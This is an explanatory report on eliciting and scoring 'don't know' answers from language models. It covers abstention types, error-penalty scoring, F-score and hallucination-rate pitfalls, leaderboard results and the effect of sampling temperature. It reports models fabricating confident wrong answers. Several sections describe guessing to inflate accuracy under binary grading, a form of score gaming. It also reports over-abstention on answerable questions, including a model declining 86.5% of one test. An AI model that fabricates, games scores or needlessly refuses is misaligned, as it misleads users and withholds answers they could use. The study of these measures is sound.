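# Eliciting and Scoring "Don't Know" Answers from Language Models, and the Effect of Sampling Temperature

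## What a "don't know" answer is, and what temperature does

A large language model writes text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Given a factual question, it can answer, decline to answer, or hedge. Researchers measure how reliable a model is on facts by asking it hundreds or thousands of questions and grading the replies. The score depends on what the model has learned, how the researchers treat replies that contain no plain answer, and the settings used to generate the text. One of those settings, the sampling temperature, controls how random the choice of each piece is.

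*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 1,000 short factual questions. One asks for the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, which is June 24, 1896. A model might give that date, give a wrong one such as "March 3, 1901", reply "I don't know", or reply "I'm not sure, but I think it was June 24, 1896".

Anyone with the answer key can mark the two plain dates. "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, since it gives the user no answer but doesn't mislead them. The hedged date is correct, but it comes with a warning that could equally have accompanied a wrong date. Before the test starts, the evaluator must decide whether to count "I don't know" as an error and whether to count a hedged guess as an answer. Under the grading rules of Haas and colleagues, a hedged response gets credit if it settles on the correct answer.

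These choices can decide which model looks better. On the 1,000 questions, Claude Opus 4 gave 192 right answers and 163 wrong ones, and left 645 questions unanswered. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 278 right answers and 691 wrong ones, and left 31 unanswered. Haas and colleagues rank models by an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The two models nearly tie on that score, at 28.3 for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the better choice for a user who wants as many right answers as possible, while Claude Opus 4 is better for someone who acts on whatever the model replies.

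Two models can also swap ranks depending on whether accuracy is measured over all questions or only over those each model attempted. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on factual questions without search access. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of all the questions correctly, and o3 answered 57.0%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 was more accurate on the questions each model attempted, at 64.3% to 58.2%.

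An *abstention* is a reply that gives no answer because the model does not know, is unsure, or holds that the question has no answer. An *attempt* is a reply that gives an answer, right or wrong. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the model attempts. On SimpleQA Verified, for example, coverage was 35.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 96.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Reasons for declining

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, sorts the reasons for declining to answer into three groups. The first is problems with the query, which may leave out necessary details ("What causes the symptoms?") or ask something no one can know, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. The second is gaps in the model's knowledge, as when it has seen too little text about an obscure person to answer an answerable question about them. The third is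 conflict with human values, either because an answer could do harm or because the question treats the model as a person ("Can you promise to keep my secrets?").

The survey treats abstention as a matter of degree. In its scheme, a system's designer scores each exchange from 0 to 1 on whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is, and how well the query and reply agree with human values. A zero on any of these means full abstention, and a one on all of them means a full answer. Anything in between can produce partial abstention, such as an "I don't know" followed by a guess. The hedged date for Racim is an example of partial abstention.

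Wen and colleagues also adopt from earlier work a list of five forms that an abstaining reply can take:

- it states that the model cannot help;
- it disputes the question;
- it sets out several views and prefers none of them;
- it answers cautiously, with a disclaimer about some risk;
- it gives no concrete answer, for want of knowledge or certainty.

Only the last is "I don't know" in the everyday sense. When a question is based on a mistake, disputing it is often the better reply.

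For grading, the most useful distinction is between a fact that the model lacks and an answer that does not exist. A guess may be right if an answer exists, so declining gives up that chance, whereas every specific answer is wrong if none exists. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) instead counts a question about the author of an invented novel as a limit of the model's knowledge. An evaluator would do better to group it with the unanswerable questions, since there is no author to know about.

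Questions can be unanswerable for different reasons. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, grouped into six categories: the answer is unknown to anyone, the question contains a false premise, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal viewpoint, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intent is unclear. In one example, a dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give her. A good reply asks for the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. Under the benchmark's definition, that reply is an abstention even though it doesn't contain the words "I don't know".

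A *safety refusal*, in which a model declines a harmful request, is different from a "don't know" answer. The model may well have the information, but its developer does not want it shared. The wording of the two can still be much the same. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two behaviours in open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contained a prompt beyond the model's knowledge, a prompt that violated safety rules, and a harmless, answerable counterpart to each. Inside the models, the two kinds of refusal shared a large component, but each also had a component of its own, most visibly in the later layers.

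Graders often don't make this distinction. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, uses one label for replies in which the model says it doesn't know, refuses to answer, or is too vague to make a factual claim. If a model mistakes a harmless factual question for a dangerous one and refuses to answer, a grader using that prompt counts the refusal with honest "don't know" replies. The rest of this report discusses safety refusals only where they distort a count in this way.

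### Answerable and unanswerable questions

A test made up only of unanswerable questions can't distinguish caution from a habit of declining, because a model that declines everything gets full marks. Some models come close to declining everything. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added the option "Cannot be determined" to three multiple-choice tests on which that option is never correct. One small model chose it on 86.5% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test, and its accuracy was 49 percentage points lower than on the same test without the option.

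A test made up only of answerable questions has the opposite problem, because it cannot detect *fabrication*, which is giving a specific answer to a question that has none. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, a study from the company Kamiwaza AI, Roig (2026) generated sets of documents and asked models about people and things that appear nowhere in them, and about details missing from particular documents. With documents of about 32,000 tokens at temperature 0, two models from the Qwen3 family had nearly the same overall accuracy, 89.8% and 89.3%, but on the questions without an answer, one fabricated 14.9% of the time and the other 22.8%. Roig concludes that finding facts and resisting fabrication are separate abilities, so a score for one is a poor measure of the other.

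The two kinds of question should also resemble each other, or a model could tell them apart by style. Itai and colleagues built pairs that differ in a single phrase. In one pair, the first question asks when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and the second omits "2006", so it could refer to more than one film. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their unanswerable mathematics and science questions by copying answerable ones and deleting information needed to solve them.

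The table below gives invented results for a test of 200 questions.

| | Model answered | Model declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Should answer** (an answer exists) | 120 (90 right, 30 wrong) | 30 | 150 |
| **Should decline** (no answer exists) | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Coverage is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The model fabricated on 20 of the 50 unanswerable questions, or 40%.

A *false abstention* means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly. The model declined 30 answerable questions, but the table cannot show how many of these were false abstentions. The model may not have known some of the answers, in which case declining was sensible. To find out, the evaluator can ask the 30 questions again without allowing the model to decline. If 12 of the new answers are right, the test contained up to 12 false abstentions, and fewer if some of those answers were lucky guesses.

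Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this check on true-or-false logic problems in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They collected the problems on which three models had chosen "Unknown", removed that option and asked again. The models then got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Suppose a model could solve a share k of these problems and guessed the rest at even odds. Then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k = 0.32. On that assumption, about a third of the abstentions were false. This figure comes from logic problems with two possible answers and may not apply to questions like the one about Racim's birthday.

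Published recall rates can use different denominators. AbstentionBench reports *recall* as the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, which is 30 out of 50, or 60%, in the table. The recall formula in the survey by Wen and colleagues also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions, so the same replies give 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

### Sampling and temperature

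All of these counts can change when the evaluator runs the same questions on the same model again, because most systems choose their words partly at random. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The model then repeats the process with that token added to the text. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

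p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens j and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between the scores, so the likeliest token wins more often. Dividing by a large T shrinks the gaps and evens out the odds.

Suppose that only three tokens can open the reply to the question about Racim: "June", which leads to the right date; "I", which leads to "I don't know"; and "March", which leads to a wrong date. With invented scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives these probabilities:

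| First token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| I | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| March | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The model's scores and the order of the tokens are the same in every column, but the chance of "I don't know" rises from about one in nine to almost one in three as temperature increases. If "I" had the highest score, a higher temperature would make abstention rarer, so the direction of the effect depends on the question and the model. Temperature also affects how often two runs agree. The chance that one of two runs abstains and the other answers is 2 × 0.245 × 0.755, or 37%, at T = 1, compared with 21% at T = 0.5.

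Real replies are longer, and the first token may not determine whether the model abstains. A reply that starts with "I" may become "I don't know" or "I think it was June 24". Each sampled token is added to the text the model uses to score the next one, so a small early difference can lead to an answer in one run and an abstention in the next.

The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software treats that setting as *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before sampling. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 removes "March" and leaves "June" and "I".

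Researchers have no standard sampling temperature for measuring abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues used 0.8 unless they stated otherwise, *What the Abstention Option Measures* used 0.3, and Ling and colleagues used 0 by default on models that allow it. Haas and colleagues used each provider's default settings. A difference between two published abstention rates may therefore be partly due to different sampling settings.

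An evaluator first decides how to score an abstention relative to a right and a wrong answer. Next, the evaluator writes the prompt, choosing whether to offer abstention as a reply, whether to state the scoring rule, and whether to ask for a confidence level. The evaluator then sets the temperature and, for models that reason before they reply, the amount of reasoning. After the model replies, a grader separates abstentions from attempted answers, and the evaluator combines repeated runs that disagree.

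## Deciding what "don't know" is worth

The simplest scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. Abstaining then scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model with any chance of guessing correctly raises its expected score by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Observation 1) and argue that it helps explain why models still make up facts after training meant to prevent this.

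### Why plain accuracy favours guessing

The proof assumes that each question has a finite set of plausible replies, some of them abstentions. A *binary* grader gives every reply either 0 or 1, gives 1 to at least one reply, and gives 0 to every abstention. A reply's expected score is the probability the model assigns to that reply earning the point. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, the expected score is 0 for every abstention and above 0 for at least one other reply, because some reply must earn the point. The reply with the highest expected score is therefore never an abstention.

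If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, even when the chance of being right is tiny. A model with no information about someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of naming the right day, so a guess is worth about 0.003 points on average. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, which would score the same as three abstentions.

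The same logic distorts rankings. Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that signals uncertainty correctly and never makes anything up, and a Model B that is identical except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. Some of B's guesses will be right, so B outscores A on any test that counts only correct answers.

Observation 1 assumes that a right answer exists. If a question has none, the evaluator can give the point for abstaining, and abstaining then raises accuracy. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about the paper, notes that no model can reach 100% accuracy by answering everything, because some real-world questions are unanswerable.

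Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks covering science questions, mathematics, reasoning, instruction-following and software repair. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10, but the rubric may still place an honest "I don't know" below a "fair" reply that contains made-up facts. Language models grade answers in four of the ten benchmarks, and they sometimes accept a confident wrong answer, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

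It is debatable whether all ten should change. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the testing company's test of factual knowledge, separates facts, which a model should never make up, from tasks such as writing new software features, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. Kalai and colleagues want penalties in mainstream tests too, and name SWE-bench, a test of software repair, as a candidate. Much depends on who checks the output, since a wrong date that nobody looks up does more harm than a failed patch that automatic tests catch.

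Scoring a bad answer as zero doesn't penalize guessing if abstaining also scores zero. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, any material hallucination reduces the credit for a task to zero. This is stricter than ordinary grading because the model also loses credit for everything else in the document. But a model that hands in nothing also gets zero, so a doubtful document can't score worse than no document.

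### The error penalty

For abstention to pay, a wrong answer must score less than an abstention. The usual way to arrange this is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the *error penalty*. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p − L(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

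p > L/(1 + L) = t

The *threshold* t is the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected score than saying "don't know". An evaluator can also choose t first and then set L = t/(1 − t).

| Error penalty L | Threshold t |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues suggest 50%, 75% and 90% as natural thresholds. Their preprint lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but by their formula it is 3.

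Exams for people have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues list the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE, the competitions of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. On a multiple-choice question with k options, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) makes t equal to 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. With five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point reduces the average gain from blind guessing to zero. Open questions have no such fixed chance of a correct guess, so the evaluator has to choose L on other grounds.

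Some tests give partial credit for abstaining instead of subtracting points for errors. The two schemes are the same rule on different scales. Adding L to every score and dividing by 1 + L converts penalties to credits, so that a correct answer still earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns L/(1 + L), which is t. Averages change in the same way, so rankings stay the same, but a model with a negative score on the penalty scale can have a respectable-looking positive score on the credit scale.

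The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* analysed pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, d for a rejection and 0 for a correct classification. The expected penalty for classifying is 1 − p, so the system should reject when 1 − p exceeds d, or equivalently when p is below 1 − d. Setting d = 1/(1 + L) gives the threshold above.

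The rule determines whether answering has a higher expected score than "don't know" for a given p, but the model's own estimate of p may be inaccurate. The later discussion of calibration covers this problem.

### One pair of results, several measures

A later version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports how two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, performed on SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer, and Haas and colleagues later refined it into SimpleQA Verified. The rubric in the comparison of the two models was closed, meaning that the prompt did not mention any penalty.

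The first three rows of the table give the results, and the other rows are calculated from them. Penalty scores are in points per 100 questions. The last column shows *always-abstain*, the policy of declining every question.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always-abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (plain accuracy) | 16.0% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 2.6% | 100% |
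| Score at L = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| Score at L = 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |
| Accuracy on attempts | 43.5% | 21.1% | undefined |
| SimpleQA F-score | 23.4 | 20.9 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 24.8% | 96.7% | 0% |

On plain accuracy o4-mini wins by 4.6 points. On every other measure that compares them, GPT-5-mini wins, usually by a wide margin.

A very small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking. The two models tie when 16.0 − 20.8L = 20.6 − 76.8L, which gives L = 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. The corresponding threshold is 7.6%. For every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 60.6 more than GPT-5-mini and got 4.6 more right and 56 more wrong, so a net 7.6% of its extra attempts were correct. If a wrong answer does even a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good, GPT-5-mini is the better choice.

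Neither model beats always abstaining at L = 1. A model scores above 0 only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold t. This requires t below 43.5% (L below 0.77) for GPT-5-mini and t below 21.1% (L below 0.27) for o4-mini.

These negative scores partly reflect how Wei and colleagues chose the questions. Question writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong, so SimpleQA is much harder than the mix of questions an ordinary user asks. A score below 0 means that, at that penalty, the model would have scored higher by answering "don't know" to every question like these, but it may still be useful for other questions.

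The original results show the same pattern in a more extreme form. All eight models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 score below 0 at L = 1, because none got half its attempts right. Claude 3 Haiku answered only 5.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, but it scores higher at L = 1 (−14.5 compared with −22.6) because it left three-quarters of the questions unanswered. An evaluator who finds that ordering absurd is in effect judging L = 1 to be too high for the intended use.

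### How a model can score well without being reliable

A developer can raise a model's plain accuracy by having it guess instead of abstain, without teaching it anything. If GPT-5-mini had guessed on the questions it left unanswered and got 7.3% of those guesses right, it would have matched o4-mini's accuracy. So when two models have very different coverage, a gap of a few points in accuracy is weak evidence of which one knows more.

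Accuracy on attempts has the opposite weakness. A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest gets 100%. Wei and colleagues combine the two measures into the *F-score*, the same measure that Haas and colleagues call F1. With c correct answers, i wrong ones and n unanswered questions, it equals

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues, crediting Kalai, point out a flaw in the F-score: a model raises its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure, whatever the values of c, i and n.

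The formula rewards much weaker guesses than that. Replacing one abstention with an attempt always adds 1 to the denominator and adds 2 to the numerator with probability p. This raises the F-score, F, on average if 2p is greater than F, so a guess helps when its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. That threshold is close to 50% only for a nearly perfect model. For GPT-5-mini, with an F-score of 23.4, it is 11.7%.

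If GPT-5-mini had answered all the questions it declined and got 15% of them right, its F-score would have risen from 23.4 to 25.5, but its share of wrong answers would have risen from 20.8% to 74.5%. The F-score's implied penalty for wrong answers also changes from model to model, so it is a poor guide for evaluators who have a particular penalty in mind. Wei and colleagues recommend the penalty score for evaluators who want a single number without this loophole and are willing to pick a somewhat arbitrary penalty for the intended use.

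The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. It shows how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer. But a model that never answers has a rate of 0%, so the rate means little without accuracy.

Hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose GPT-5-mini learned the correct answers to half of the questions it had declined, and nothing else changed. It would make as many errors as before, but the share of questions it didn't answer correctly would fall from 84.0% to 52.4% of the test, so its hallucination rate would rise from 25% to 40%.

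The name "hallucination rate" is also easy to misread. o4-mini's rate is 97%, but 79% of its answers were wrong, and it answered 77% of all the questions wrongly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those two figures can't both be right under that definition. The rate is actually wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, so Gemini was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all the questions.

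The penalty score also allows a trivial strategy, since a model that declines every question scores 0. At L = 1, that beats both models in the example. This is reasonable if errors really are that harmful, but a leaderboard that shows only the penalty score could rank a model that answers nothing above one that answers thousands of questions correctly. Reporting coverage as well would make the difference visible.

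### AA-Omniscience

The best-known current test with an error penalty is *AA-Omniscience*. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Its main measure, then called the Omniscience Index and now the net score, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The result runs from −100 to 100. This measure is the penalty score at L = 1, so it implies a threshold of 50%.

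When the index launched in November 2025, only three models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first, with a score slightly above 0. The most accurate models ranked lower because they guessed too often when they didn't know the answer.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. A language model grades each reply as correct, wrong, a partial answer or not attempted. Partial answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator. Each model answers every question once. The temperature is 0 for models that do not reason before replying and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value.

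Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places for both net score and accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The settings below control how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Claude Fable 5.2, effort setting | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 79% | 67 |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 |
| High | 77% | 64 |

Other models have the lowest hallucination rates: 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, and 8% for the small model LFM3-1.7B. In an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B, run without reasoning, ranked first at 1%. Models this small know relatively little, so their high rank mainly shows that they often decline to answer.

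Fable 5.2 shows how far the measures can diverge. If partial answers score 0, the gap between its accuracy and its net score at maximum effort implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. That leaves 9% that it declined or answered in part. It therefore lacked the right answer on only about 21% of the questions, but it guessed wrong on more than half of those, a hallucination rate of about 57%. A model that got 10% right, got 12% wrong and declined 78% would make the same number of errors but have a hallucination rate of 13%.

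In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose only modestly, so most of the improvement must have come from replacing wrong answers with abstentions or partial answers. Both figures come from the original set of questions, so they aren't comparable with those on the October leaderboard.

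Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, but instead of the net score it uses accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. This combination can lower a very accurate model's score when it answers more questions correctly. With 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 declined out of 100, the test contributes 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21), or 10.04 points, to the index. If the model then correctly answered one of the questions it had declined, and made no more errors, the contribution would fall to 10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20), or 10.00. Under the net score, replacing an abstention with a correct answer always adds a point.

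### Who should set the penalty

L should come from the consequences of each kind of reply, and those differ between uses. Let the values of a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer be R, A and W, in any common unit such as minutes or money. Shifting and rescaling them so that an abstention is worth 0 and a right answer 1 gives

L = (A − W) / (R − A)

In an invented example, an office assistant saves an employee 10 minutes with a right answer, saves nothing by abstaining, and causes 30 minutes of repairs with a wrong answer. The penalty L is then 3, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If each abstention also wastes 2 minutes, L falls to 28/12, or about 2.3, and the threshold falls to 70%. On questions as hard as those in the SimpleQA example, both models there would do worse under either penalty than if they always abstained.

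Now suppose a researcher checks every answer against a reliable source before using it. A right answer still saves 10 minutes, but a wrong one wastes only 30 seconds, so L is 0.05. At that penalty, o4-mini scores 16.8 and GPT-5-mini 15.0, so o4-mini becomes the better choice. The people who run the application and those who are affected by its errors can estimate these gains and losses, but a benchmark's publisher can't know them for every reader.

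Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, even if the value is arbitrary or random. They argue that a model given the threshold can adapt to it, so one model could be best at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, each model has to use a fixed level of caution, and no imperfect model can be best for everyone. A later section examines how well models follow such instructions.

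A single penalty is crude even within one test. AA-Omniscience applies L = 1 to law, health and software engineering, although a wrong drug interaction and a wrong function name rarely do equal damage. A date that is wrong by a day also gets the same penalty as one that is wrong by a century. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out such differences. An evaluator with a specific use in mind can set a separate L for each type of question, but then has to defend more numbers.

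For a general leaderboard, the most useful step is to publish each model's shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions, so that readers can apply any penalty L. If model B has both more correct and more wrong answers than model A, their ranking flips at L = (c_B − c_A)/(i_B − i_A), where c and i are the shares of correct and wrong answers. An evaluator who wants a single score should choose L before seeing the results, because raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 changes the winner in the SimpleQA example.

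## Offering "don't know" as a reply

Penalizing errors can reward caution only if the model is free to abstain. Many evaluators never mention abstention in the prompt. Others add a sentence permitting "I don't know", list it as an answer option, or urge the model to be careful. These sample prompts apply each approach to the question about Mohammed Racim.

| Approach | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Saying nothing | When was the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born? Reply with the date only. |
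| Permitting it | When was the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born? Reply with the date only. If you don't know, reply "I don't know". |
| Adding an option | When was the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born? A. June 24, 1896. B. March 3, 1901. C. May 9, 1889. D. Unknown. Reply with one letter. |
| Urging caution | When was the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born? A wrong date would do serious harm, so give one only if you are certain. Otherwise reply "I don't know". |

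### Permission and warnings

Adding one sentence that allows "I don't know" can change most of a model's replies. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. GPT-5 mini attempted 97% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention abstention, and 29% when the prompt asked for "I don't know" in cases of uncertainty. With the same instruction, the share attempted fell from 99.9% to 70% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and the small open model Llama-3-8B attempted only 0.2%. The instruction doesn't specify how uncertain a model should be before it abstains, so each model in effect applies its own threshold.

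Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found similar sensitivity in 12 versions of small open models. On short factual questions, the models abstained 4% of the time when the prompt didn't mention abstention and 55% of the time when a sentence permitted it. In prompts that also stated a scoring rule (covered in the next section), limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%.

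Small details in a prompt can further encourage a model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses pairs of prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other also permitting "I don't know". One of the permissive prompts also lists "I don't know" first among its examples of a correctly formatted answer.

Warnings were an early way to encourage abstention. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) wrote two "abstain clauses" for multiple-choice questions that already had an "I Don't Know/None of the above" option. The milder clause warned of extreme harm from any wrong answer. The extreme clause added a personal plea: "If you make mistakes, I will be imprisoned and fined". For half of the questions, none of the other options was correct.

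On questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition, the extreme clause led GPT-4 Turbo to abstain on 62% of the unanswerable questions, up from 33%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 48% to 38%. A harsher warning did not always make a model more cautious. On general academic questions, the milder clause raised the abstention rate of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 14% to 64%, while the extreme clause raised it much less.

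Researchers still use such warnings. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, reuses the threat of prison almost word for word. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a calmer prompt that adds a fifth choice for abstaining and includes the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry." These warnings imply a penalty for errors but don't specify its size, so an evaluator can't determine how often a model should abstain.

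### Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions

Ling and colleagues ran the same questions with and without "Unknown" as an answer option to measure its effect. They used 1,000 logic problems in which the model is given some facts and has to decide whether a conclusion is true or false. Half came from FLD, a synthetic set, and half from FOLIO, which states its facts in everyday language. They also used 2,000 four-option questions on science, medicine, logic and general academic subjects. Every question had a correct answer among its original options, so "Unknown" was always wrong.

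The table shows the results for the logic problems. The last column, calculated from the others, gives each model's accuracy on the problems it attempted when it could reply "don't know".

| Model and problem set | Accuracy without option | Accuracy with option | Chose "Unknown" | Accuracy on attempts with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 93.5% |
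| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 92.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 93.6% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. On the four-option questions, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" on more than 7.4% of any set. GPT-5.4-nano chose it on 5.6% of the four-option logic questions, although it got about half of them wrong.

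Ling and colleagues then varied the true-or-false prompt to find the cause. Labelling the choices A, B and C made little difference, and moving "Unknown" to another position changed abstention by at most 4.1 points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" had no significant effect. Even with the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean", abstention rates were within 6.2 points of those for "Unknown". One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

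From this, Ling and colleagues conclude that adding an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means. Their prompts don't fully support that conclusion. When they replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean", they left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the instruction to judge whether the conclusion was true, false "or undetermined". "Cerulean" was the only label left for "undetermined", so a model could infer its meaning. A fairer test would add the random word to the original true-or-false instruction.

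"Unknown" can also be the correct answer in this kind of logic. FLD and FOLIO both use it to label problems whose facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. With only two labels, a model that can't prove a conclusion can guess "False". Adding "Unknown" requires it to distinguish conclusions that the facts disprove from those they leave open. This may explain why results on the four-option questions barely changed, since "Unknown" is rarely a sensible answer to a school science question.

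The models partly distinguished problems whose correct answer was "Unknown" from those with a true-or-false answer. They chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of 600 further problems where it was correct, compared with 34.5% of the true-or-false problems. They also chose it more often on problems that needed longer proofs.

### How many of the abstentions were false

When Ling and colleagues asked again without the "don't know" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had abstained on, which, as calculated earlier, implies that they knew about a third of the answers. The success rate ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across combinations of model and problem set. The lowest rate, which is no better than chance, was GPT-5.4-nano's on FLD, and that combination produced about a third of all the abstentions.

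Ling and colleagues may also have helped the models by the way they asked again. They continued the same conversation, told the model to pay more attention, and added that the problem "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". The model therefore had a second attempt and a strong hint that an answer existed.

The runs without the option give a cleaner estimate because they contained no hint. Adding the option reduced the number of correct answers by 19.8 per 100 problems and produced 34.5 abstentions. If the number of correct answers on the other problems did not change, the models had originally got 19.8/34.5, or 57%, of the problems they later abstained on right. By the same calculation, they knew only about 15% of the answers.

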